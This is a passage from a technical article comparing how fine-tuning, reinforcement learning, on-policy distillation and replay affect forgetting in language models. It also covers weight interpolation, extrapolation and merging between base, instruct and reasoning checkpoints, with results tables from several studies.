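With 541 prompts, a four-point lead is only suggestive, and an unlucky score at λ = 1 would make all the neighbouring models look better. The base model follows few of these instructions, so even if the peak is real, it is hard to attribute to problems that only the base model could solve. More likely, post-training overshot the best point for this test, and moving back toward the base model corrected that. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested by Hu and colleagues did best on IFEval at the instruct end, so whether a model overshoots probably depends on how its developers trained it.

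## How the training method changes the cost

Training methods that teach a skill equally well can do very different amounts of damage to a model's other abilities, so the damage is not a fixed result of learning the skill. Huang, Peng and colleagues taught mathematics to the Qwen2.5 7B base model with many methods, two of which raised its score from 35.3 to 46.9. Orthogonal fine-tuning lowered general ability by 2.6 points, while MiSS, a relative of LoRA, lowered it by 14.2.

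The exact gap means little, because orthogonal fine-tuning lost 11.0 points at another setting. A more consistent difference appeared when they trained all the weights, either by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions or by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives the changes in points:

| Model and subject | Fine-tuning: new subject | Fine-tuning: general ability | Reinforcement learning: new subject | Reinforcement learning: general ability |
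|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B base, mathematics | +15.3 | −12.7 | +12.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, medicine | +7.3 | −12.6 | −0.1 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, mathematics | +6.1 | −13.2 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, medicine | +2.8 | −27.0 | +4.4 | −1.2 |

Reinforcement learning did less damage in every row, but in three of the four it also taught the model less, which may explain the smaller loss. That explanation doesn't apply to the last row, where reinforcement learning taught Llama more medicine and lowered its general ability by about one point instead of 27.

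### Outside answers and the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in who writes the training text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer that a person or another model wrote, even if the model in training would have solved the problem correctly in different words. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Researchers call text on-policy if the model in training wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere.

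Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in its usual style or in an unfamiliar one, and sometimes gets it wrong:

| Model | Right, usual style | Right, unfamiliar style | Wrong | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Trained on its own right answers | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Trained on outside answers in the unfamiliar style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

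Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p is the trained model, q is the original and the sum runs over the possible answers y. Keeping only the right answers, in their original proportions, gives the smallest distance that any always-right model can have. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the original model was right, which is −log 0.6, or 0.51.

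*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) starts from the fact that each step of reinforcement learning samples answers the model already finds likely and shifts probability towards the successful ones. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, repeating this step leads to, of all the models that always answer correctly, the one closest to the starting model. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, and how far it moves the model depends on who wrote the answers it trains on.

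### Does a smaller change mean less forgetting?

To compare the methods fairly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best retention each method achieved for a given level of new skill. They started from the instruct version of Qwen2.5 3B and taught it to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. The written solutions for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model. They measured forgetting with six other tests, including MMLU and IFEval.

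Scores on the other tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on chemistry with larger models (7B and 14B), these started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off.

The researchers used a toy experiment to test whether distance from the original model caused the forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. An answer counted as correct if it was even for an even digit or odd for an odd one. For an image of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, so many different networks would score perfectly. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

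They then tried to predict forgetting from measures of how much the network had changed. The KL divergence from the original network's predictions to the trained network's, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation, whichever training method they used. (The theorem concerns the divergence in the opposite direction, which explained 93%.) Changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. The size of the weight difference Δ is therefore a poor guide to forgetting, as well as to how much the answers change.

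For the strongest test, the researchers built an ideal set of answers for supervised fine-tuning. They drew the answers from whichever always-correct distribution was closest to the original network's. Fine-tuning on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of answers mattered and the training algorithm gave no special protection. In another run, fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

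Reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning in that it learns from mistakes, by making wrong answers less likely. Some researchers had credited this for its better retention. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two explanations by training language models on chemistry in four ways:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside answers** | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO (a preference-tuning method) |
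| **The model's own answers** | Fine-tuning on its own successes | GRPO |

The two methods in each row behaved alike. Learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting, with or without the mistakes. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that on-policy methods cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

The many weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged don't seem to explain its better retention either. When the researchers trained with 32-bit numbers, which reduce rounding, no weights were left unchanged, but performance stayed the same.

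In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, a strong relationship that still leaves room for other causes. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger change on the new task disrupts old abilities.

### On-policy distillation

Learning from the model's own answers and learning from another model are not exclusive. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a frozen teacher model assesses every token of it. The feedback for a token is

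log q(token) − log p(token),

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. If the teacher finds a token more likely than the student does, training makes that token more likely. The student gets much more detailed guidance than a single right-or-wrong mark, and it gets it on text it actually produces.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, compared this method with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained five Qwen base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Five mathematics tests measured learning, and seven others, covering facts, common sense, reasoning and instruction-following, measured retention. No model received a chat template at any point, so differences in prompts can't explain the results. These are the averages for Qwen2.5 7B, with the change from the base model in brackets:

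| Training | Mathematics | Other tests | Change in predictions, mathematics | Change in predictions, other tests | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.1 | 49.8 | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.9 (+9.8) | 45.3 (−4.5) | 7.70 | 2.63 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.6 (+6.5) | 50.1 (+0.2) | 4.06 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Distillation from Qwen3 8B base | 24.2 (−1.9) | 47.1 (−2.7) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.65 |
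| Distillation from the fine-tuned model | 28.3 (+2.2) | 47.1 (−2.7) | 7.08 | 1.94 | 0.27 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement-learned model | 32.3 (+6.2) | 49.6 (−0.2) | 4.22 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised mathematics scores the most, but it also lowered scores on other tests the most. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning raised its mathematics score by 16.0 points and lowered its average on the other tests by 2.8, while reinforcement learning raised mathematics by 14.1 and the other tests by 0.8. Reinforcement learning therefore improved mathematics without an overall loss on the other tests, which a strictly zero-sum trade-off would not allow. Scores on some individual tests could still have fallen, because these figures are averages.

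The next two columns show how far each model's next-token predictions moved from the base model's, in hundredths of a nat. Xu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The ratio ρ divides the change outside mathematics by the change within it:

ρ = change on the other tests / change on the mathematics tests.

A low value means that training mostly affected the intended subject. For the same amount of change in mathematics, supervised fine-tuning caused about four times as much change elsewhere as reinforcement learning did.

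A high ρ doesn't always mean heavy forgetting. Distillation from the Qwen3 8B base model has by far the highest ρ in the table, mainly because it changed the mathematics predictions so little, but it lost less on the other tests than supervised fine-tuning did. Forgetting was more consistently related to the amount of change outside mathematics than to ρ.

This complicates the rule from Shenfeld and colleagues, which predicts forgetting from change on the new task alone. Reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5 7B's mathematics predictions almost seven times as much as distillation from the Qwen3 8B base model did, yet only distillation lowered scores on the other tests. The two papers measure change differently, so the conflict isn't exact. Change on the other tests also unsurprisingly goes with lower scores on those tests. The rule from Shenfeld and colleagues would be more useful if it held,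 because a developer can measure change on the new task without listing every ability that might suffer.

The distillation results also show that forgetting depends on what the feedback rewards as well as on who wrote the training text. All three students wrote their own training text, but the student of the fine-tuned model still took on much of its teacher's forgetting. With Qwen3 8B, that student lost 4.1 points on the other tests, while its teacher lost 2.8.

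Some of the teacher's feedback simply rewards habits of wording. More than 99% of the written solutions used for fine-tuning began with "Okay" or "Alright", and the fine-tuned teachers learned to do the same. The students rarely began that way, so the teachers penalized their usual openings. When the researchers ignored only the feedback on the first token, mathematics scores rose by an average of 3.4 points across the five models. Scores on the other tests changed by about half a point at most.

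Xu and colleagues also tried transferring only the changes that post-training had made to a larger teacher. At each token, they subtracted the logits of the teacher's base version from those of its trained version, then added the difference to the logits of the smaller student's own base model. This is the same arithmetic as adding a weight difference to another model, but it works on predictions, so the two models can have different sizes. Qwen3 4B gained 14.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.2 points elsewhere when it received the changes Qwen3 8B had learned through reinforcement learning. Its own reinforcement learning had raised its mathematics score by 10.0 points.

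Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high as the other main methods, which weakens the comparison because high learning rates generally increase forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods, so this objection applies less to their result.

### Scaling each method's weight change

The training method also affects where the best model lies on the line from the base model through the trained one. Xu and colleagues multiplied the weight changes from their runs by λ, so λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is here the model trained on mathematics. They tested λ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and looked for models that beat the trained one on both the mathematics average and the average of the other tests.

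All such models were at λ = 0.8 or below for supervised fine-tuning and distillation from fine-tuned models, and at 1.2 or above for reinforcement learning and distillation from models trained with it. The other scores stayed close to the base model's in the reinforcement-learning runs, even beyond λ = 1, whereas going further in the fine-tuning direction increased forgetting.

The fine-tuning result agrees with the overshoot that Huang, Peng and colleagues found. The reinforcement-learning runs appear to have stopped too soon, and extrapolation, which Hu and colleagues also tried with instruct models, partly compensated. But λ = 1 is just the point where training ended. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that learning rates and the amount of training can shift the best λ, and the learning rates here differed tenfold. Overshoot might therefore appear in a longer reinforcement-learning run or disappear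 with gentler fine-tuning. They also used one run per method and model, and reported any λ that did better on the tests, so some of the improvements may be luck.

Their measurements of the distilled students show that models can behave similarly even when their weights are far apart. The Qwen2.5 7B student of the reinforcement-learned model closed 99% of the original gap between its mathematics predictions and its teacher's, but its weights were still 94% as far from the teacher's as the base model's were. Most of the change in the student's weights was off the straight line between the base model and the teacher. The models on that line are only a few of those that could combine the old abilities with the new one.

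### Reinforcement learning without a right answer

All this is about training on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is only indirectly relevant to general instruction-following, where developers rely on a reward model or another judge.

Older results suggest that the advantage may not carry over to training with a reward model. InstructGPT and the OpenLLaMA model that Lin and colleagues trained also learned from their own answers, yet both got worse at translation and reading comprehension. A likely reason is that a right-or-wrong check stops changing the model once it reliably gets a problem right, whereas a reward model can nearly always score one answer above another, so training keeps changing the model.

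Even with checkable answers, a higher average score can hide a loss. When Huang, Peng and colleagues extended their mathematics training from 200 steps to 500, the average score on a single attempt rose from 47.6 to 48.9, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 78.6% to 73.6%. The model had become more reliable on some problems but no longer solved others in any of the 64 attempts. In theory, reinforcement learning keeps the original proportions among right answers, but in practice it can make the model favour fewer of them. The researchers found that moving the weights back towards the base model recovered part of this loss too.

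*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual test problems through reinforcement learning and finds that models learn to solve some that they later fail. The paper proposes training again on successful answers from earlier in the run, which better preserves the range of problems the model can solve when given many attempts.

### Replay and penalties for drift

Replay is also the main remedy for forgetting caused by supervised fine-tuning. It usually requires the model's pretraining data, which few developers publish. Marek and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model generate the replay text. They give it only the special token that marks the start of a document and let it continue. A base model then produces something like its pretraining data. Surprisingly, so did the instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B, which produced the title of a medical trial, an account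 of the Cinderella story and the beginning of a Python program.

The model then trains on the new task with a penalty for changing its predictions on this text:

total loss = loss on the new task + c × KL(p_original‖p_trained).

Here c sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL term compares the two models' next-token predictions on the replay text. Ordinary next-token training on text that the original model wrote moves the weights in the same direction on average. It is noisier because it uses one sampled token, while the penalty uses the probabilities of all possible tokens.

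Marek and colleagues taught the Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, using about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. The drift penalty prevented almost all of this loss, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from Olmo 3's public pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo 3 text caused more forgetting than using no replay. They argue that next-token training forced the model to learn an unfamiliar mixture of text, while the penalty only trained it to keep its existing predictions.

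Replay also made training faster. Low learning rates reduce forgetting but need proportionally more steps, and in experiments with small models, replay allowed high learning rates without the usual forgetting. But replay couldn't make room for new knowledge in a model that was already at capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had seen 20 tokens of pretraining text per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, the same model could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. This could matter in practice because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

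The Verilog experiment measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, which can miss much of what instruct models forget. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruct models of about 4 billion parameters on short answers to questions about recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test graded from the probabilities the models assigned to each option, fell by only 0.4 points on average, but scores on tests that required a written answer fell by 35.

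Most of the damage coincided with a shift to shorter replies. The models' median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked to write a letter to a friend, in lowercase, urging them to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. The models had learned from the short answers in their training data to keep all their replies short.

Shi and colleagues then varied the replay text. The figures are averages over the three models and two subjects, in points:

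| Replay text | Training on it | Change on IFEval | Average loss on five general tests | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new subject's answers | Drift penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Text written from a start token | Drift penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Other authors' answers to general instructions | Next-token | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | Next-token | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
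| The model's own answers to general instructions | Drift penalty | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The models learned about the same amount in every case, but their scores on general tests fell by anywhere from 2.4 to 28.1 points. Training on text generated from a start token helped a great deal, but instruction-following still dropped by 14 points, probably because such text contains no requests or replies. With the same instructions and the same kind of training, the model's own answers worked better than answers written by people, which is further evidence in favour of on-policy text.

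The best method may have done slightly better on these tests than it would on others, because its replay instructions covered mathematics, code and instruction-following, much as the tests did. The researchers didn't check whether it preserves abilities missing from the replay text, such as refusing dangerous requests.

These experiments protect an instruct model while it learns something else. Developers sometimes use the same remedies in broader post-training. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, though that model could already follow instructions. The training mixture included some of the model's original post-training data and new answers from the unmodified model.

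Turning a base model into an instruct model is different because the developer wants to change how it responds to requests, so a strong penalty for departing from its original responses would work against the training. It makes more sense to penalize changes in its predictions on text generated from a start token, since the developer has no reason to change how the model continues an encyclopedia article or a computer program. OpenAI mixed pretraining data into InstructGPT's training for the same purpose. The newer start-token method would need no pretraining data, but neither Marek and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested it on the step from base to instruct.

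## Beyond the instruct model, and pairs that do not interpolate well

In the formula θ_base + λΔ, λ can also be greater than 1, which is called extrapolation. At λ = 1.5, every weight moves one and a half times as far from its base value as post-training moved it. If post-training stopped too early, going further in the same direction could improve the model without more training.

### Past λ = 1 in Gemma 3

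Hu and colleagues tried extrapolation on Gemma 3 12B:

| λ | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ECE on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruct) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 71.3 | 52.8 | 36.7 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 0.61 |
| 1.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0.67 |

Performance drops only slightly at λ = 1.1, where the model fails nine more of the 541 IFEval prompts than the instruct model and loses less than a point on MATH. By λ = 2, it solves almost none of the MATH problems, and its MMLU-Pro score is close to what guessing among ten options would give.

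As the model gets worse, its average confidence falls, although Hu and colleagues write that it becomes more overconfident. Its calibration gets worse because its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. Average confidence is about 93% at λ = 1, assuming that the model is overconfident at every level of confidence. At λ = 2 it is at most 79%, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE.

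IFEval and MATH scores both peak at λ = 1 and are slightly lower at 0.9 and 1.1. Google seems to have stopped training almost exactly where moving further in this direction stops improving these two abilities. MMLU-Pro, by contrast, falls from λ = 0.4 onward, and around λ = 1 it loses about 1.5 points for each 0.1 increase in λ, both before and after that point.

Hu and colleagues conclude that amplifying a weight difference is not a workable way to improve a model. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and earlier work on twelve models had found the opposite.

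### Past a preference-tuned model

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extrapolated from a different starting point. Their method, ExPO, takes a model after supervised fine-tuning and the same model after preference tuning or RLHF, then moves past the second:

θ_new = θ_preference + α(θ_preference − θ_supervised).

With the supervised model at 0 and the preference-tuned model at 1, this is λ = 1 + α. They tried λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the value whose answers scored highest under a reward model not used to train any of the models.

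Zheng and colleagues tested extrapolation on twelve public models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. All twelve improved on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points, but by only 2.1 after adjustment for length, so roughly half of the improvement came from longer answers. For InternLM2 20B, the adjustment reduced the gain from 10.1 points to 2.4. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation amplifies whatever a model learned from preference tuning, including a habit of writing at length. Average scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics rose slightly overall, so the improvement in chat scores doesn't seem to have reduced those abilities.

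Their explanation uses the same linear approximation that accounts for transferring weight differences between models. If Ω measures how well a model satisfies human preferences, and Δ is now the change from preference tuning alone, then

Ω(θ_preference + αΔ) ≈ Ω(θ_preference) + α∇Ω(θ_preference) · Δ.

A small step further helps as long as Ω is still rising in that direction when training ends. Zheng and colleagues give two reasons to expect Ω to be still rising. Preference training usually penalises the model for moving far from where it started, and preference labels on whole answers give the model only a sparse signal to learn from.

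To test this, they trained the same supervised model on different shares of a preference dataset and extrapolated from each result. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

| Preference data used | Trained model (%) | After extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

Extrapolating from the model trained on 20% of the data gave a better model than training on all of it. But the model trained on 40% gained the least from extrapolation, so the amount of training can't be the only thing that matters. Zheng and colleagues think that some training runs produce a better direction for extrapolation than others.

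### Why the two results differ

Suppose post-training consists of a supervised change Δ_S and a preference change Δ_P. At λ = 1.5, the two methods produce different models:

- Extrapolating from the base model gives θ_base + 1.5Δ_S + 1.5Δ_P.
- ExPO gives θ_base + Δ_S + 1.5Δ_P.

ExPO does not amplify the change made by supervised fine-tuning. Doing so would probably help little, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match particular answers, and going further overshoots them. This explanation fits the *OPDArena* experiments, where going past λ = 1 helped the models trained with reinforcement learning but not the fine-tuned ones.

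The same λ can also move a model very different distances. If a penalty kept the change from preference training small, extending it by half is a short step, and the linear approximation may still hold. The full difference between base and instruct is larger, and Gemma's collapse by λ = 2 is far from linear. Extrapolation also helps only if training stopped early, and Gemma was already at its peak on IFEval and MATH.

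The tests differ too. Zheng and colleagues mainly measured chat quality as judged by a language model, which is close to what preference tuning trains for. Hu and colleagues didn't measure chat quality beyond λ = 1, so Gemma at λ = 1.1 might also have done better in chat. ExPO can't be used on Gemma to check this, because it needs the supervised checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues had to leave out Gemma, Llama and Qwen because they lacked those checkpoints. Researchers could try both kinds of extrapolation on Olmo 3, whose developers released the checkpoints from every stage.

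### Predicting the rest of a reinforcement-learning run

More recent work extrapolates along a single run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the extrapolation works over much longer distances. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation that the line explains. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, whereas in supervised fine-tuning of the same model the values centred on about 0.4. The test is lenient, since a random walk also averages an R² of about 0.44 against time. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning is no straighter than a random walk, while reinforcement learning is clearly straighter.

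Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the reward, rather than to the weights moving so little that any path would look straight. Weights that changed by more than 5% were just as linear, as were runs with a learning rate ten times as high, runs with a simpler optimizer, and runs that started directly from a base model. They argue that a right-or-wrong mark on a whole answer gives little information about any single token, so the effects of rare patterns mostly cancel out, leaving a steady push towards the patterns most common in successful answers. They prove that, if the model stays close enough to its starting point, the GRPO gradient keeps roughly the direction of the average gradient of successful answers at the start. Its strength varies with the success rate p as √(p/(1 − p)), which only goes from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 20% to 80%.

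They matched the performance of standard reinforcement learning 6.1 times as fast by jumping ahead along the line and periodically returning to real training. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) predicts the weights at step 500 or 1,000 from the first 125 steps. If progress is linear from the start and λ = 1 stands for step 125, those predictions are at λ = 4 and λ = 8. The method keeps only one direction of change in each weight matrix. Applying this simplification to checkpoints from actual training preserved nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

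These results also qualify the evidence against using interpolated models in place of saved checkpoints. Within a reinforcement-learning run of this kind, a model partway along the line probably resembles a checkpoint from partway through training, but the same can't be said of a line that includes supervised fine-tuning.

### Mixtures that lost answers

Interpolation can fail between λ = 0 and 1 as well. Harmon and colleagues mixed several tuned models with the models they came from, to see whether this would undo some of the forgetting, and concluded that it doesn't do so reliably. They tried two mixtures for each pair. Here λ = 0 is the starting model and λ = 1 the tuned one, the reverse of the paper's own coefficient. Each cell shows forgetting and then backward transfer, compared with the tuned model, as percentages of questions:

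| Tuned model | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 9.4 / 11.4 | 6.6 / 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, linear | 9.5 / 10.0 | 11.1 / 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, spherical | 13.4 / 9.3 | 15.3 / 7.5 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 33.1 / 1.8 | 28.0 / 4.0 |

OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 are reasoning models that other developers fine-tuned from the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B. Mixing worked very badly for OpenThinker3. On MMLU, corrected for guessing, both endpoints scored about 67%, but the λ = 0.8 mixture scored only 25%. The mixture often repeated the same words or phrases without reaching a final answer.

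OpenThinker is a much better case for mixing than the paper's conclusion suggests. These are the shares of MMLU questions each model knew, again allowing for guesses:

| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Mixture, λ = 0.2 | OpenThinker 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Liberal arts | 73.0 | 73.3 | 59.2 |

Reasoning training had raised mathematics scores by 7 points and lowered liberal arts scores by 14. The mixture kept about 70% of the mathematics gain with none of the liberal arts loss. Its forgetting score of 6.6% does not reflect this, because that score leaves out the questions the mixture newly answered correctly.

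The Qwen2.5-Coder results are harder to interpret. Harmon and colleagues write that mixing in even a small share of the starting model made performance worse, but the linear mixture at λ = 0.8 gained slightly more correct answers than it lost. It did worse in mathematics and better in culture and language. Only the spherical mixtures did clearly worse overall.

It is also unclear which two models were mixed. The paper names the Qwen2.5 7B base model and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. But in seven of eight subject groups, the number of questions its tables count as known for each model is identical to the figure for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and its instruct version, respectively. If those were the models mixed, this was an ordinary base and instruct pair, and linear mixing produced roughly no net gain or loss.

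### Whether weight drift explains the failures

Harmon and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures. One is that they mixed only two models, while other researchers often merge eight or more. This explanation seems unlikely, because İrsoy and colleagues also mixed two at a time and found gains in nearly every pair. Adding more models doesn't reliably help either. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) merged 2 to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models. Of the six merging methods they tried, only the simplest, which adds up the weight differences, reliably beat the individual models, and its gains were limited.

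The other suggestion is that the weights of these pairs had drifted unusually far apart. This is plausible because Wang's block-level study found a very large rise in loss between the small Qwen2.5 base model and its versions with extra pretraining on code or mathematics. But Harmon and colleagues didn't measure the distances. The two OpenThinker models would make a good test because they share a starting point but behaved very differently. If OpenThinker3 is no further from Qwen2.5 than OpenThinker is, drift could not be the explanation.

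Differences in the tests may explain some of the difference from earlier studies. İrsoy and colleagues mostly asked for short answers after worked examples, while Harmon and colleagues let the models reason for up to 32,768 tokens and required the answer in a fixed form on the last line. A slightly damaged model can still produce a short answer, but over thousands of tokens it has many more chances to fall into a loop or fail to finish with an answer in the required form.

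### Between an instruct and a thinking model

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, studied a pair for which long answers are the whole point. They interpolated between two post-trained versions of Qwen3 4B, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that first reasons at length. A special marker separates the Thinking model's reasoning from its answer. In this table λ = 0 is Instruct and λ = 1 is Thinking, and the scores are averages over repeated attempts:

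| λ | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME replies with the marker (%) | Tokens per AIME reply | GPQA Diamond (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 0 | 15,097 | 41.3 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 0 | 16,794 | 48.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 1.4 | 12,448 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 59.6 | 11,189 | 64.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 100 | 12,681 | 66.2 | 85.9 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 99.9 | 17,574 | 66.2 | 86.9 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 99.9 | 22,813 | 65.8 | 86.6 |

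Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, the model almost never produces the marker. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from nearly absent to nearly universal, and the AIME score rises sharply. Above 0.6, replies get longer but scores improve less and less. At λ = 0.8, the model matches the Thinking model on all three tests and uses 23% fewer tokens on AIME. A larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went through the same stages, with the middle stage at λ = 0.5 to 0.8. So did a Llama 3.1 8B pair, with the middle stage at 0.4 to 0.8.

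Long reasoning seems to appear gradually, starting well before λ = 0.4, although the marker appears suddenly. Wu and colleagues say that the model does not yet reason explicitly in the first stage, but they detect reasoning only by the marker. In their sample from λ = 0.4, the model weighs a question at length in the style of the Thinking model, then closes with the wrong marker, one meant for calling a software tool. The GPQA results suggest that this sample was not unusual. By λ = 0.4, replies were already ten times as long as the Instruct model's, and the score had made about four-fifths of its total gain, yet only 4% of replies contained the right marker.

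A sudden change like this can happen even when the weights change gradually. Suppose the marker's logit rises linearly from −10 at λ = 0 to 10 at λ = 1, while the logit of its only competitor stays at 0. The marker's probability is then 12% at λ = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.6.

The missing marker may also explain the dip on IFEval, where the model at λ = 0.5 scored 16 points below the chord. Many IFEval prompts limit the length or format of the answer. If nothing separates the reasoning from the answer, a checker is likely to treat both as the answer, and pages of reasoning will break almost any limit. Wu and colleagues similarly attribute the dip to the length of the replies. Changing the sampling settings had almost no effect at λ = 0.4, where the score stayed between 69.7% and 71.3%. The dip was gone at λ = 0.6, where every reply included the marker.

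This pair also shows that distance alone is not a reliable guide to whether two models will interpolate well. By the measure Wu and colleagues use, Instruct and Thinking are less than half as far from each other as either is from the base model, yet at least one model on the line between them follows instructions much worse than both.

They also interpolated between the base model and the Thinking model. At λ = 0.8, the mixture scored 67.7% on AIME, almost 13 points below the Thinking model. But with 64 attempts at each problem, it solved at least as many problems at least once as the Thinking model did. Moving a fifth of the way back to the base model made the reasoning model much less reliable without reducing the number of problems it could solve.

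### Added tokens and chat templates

Chat template markers cause similar trouble between base and instruct models. Each token has its own row of weights in the input layer, and usually another in the output layer. If developers add new markers during post-training, the instruct model has rows with no counterpart in the base model, so those rows can't be averaged. Keeping the instruct model's rows, as İrsoy and colleagues did for Mixtral, fixes the size mismatch, but the other layers, which determine when the model produces a marker, are still a mixture of the two models.

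Sometimes the base model already has rows for markers it never saw in pretraining. Averaging then runs without an error, which makes the problem easier to miss. The base model's rows for those markers contain nothing useful, so mixing them in only weakens what the instruct model learned. A likely symptom is that the merged model answers correctly and then keeps writing, because it no longer reliably produces the marker that ends its turn.

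When the two endpoints use different templates, no single prompt suits both. A fair test would run every mixture with each endpoint's template and report both scores. It should also count replies that never end or end with the wrong marker, so that readers can tell a formatting failure from a lost ability.

### Averaging in released models

Developers mix weights in the models they release, but the documented cases mostly combine closely related checkpoints, as in Olmo 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models trained with different data or settings at several stages of post-training. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, combined somewhat less similar models for Kimi k1.5. According to Wu and colleagues, it averaged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, to get good answers from fewer tokens.

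SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, is closer to a mixture of base and instruct. According to its developers, preference tuning had made the model worse at handling long texts. They averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then mixed 90% of the result with 10% of a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning. This brought its score on RULER, a long-text test, back to the base model's level for texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The final model is in effect an interpolation at λ = 0.9, although the earlier checkpoint wasn't a pure base model because it had already trained on written-out reasoning.
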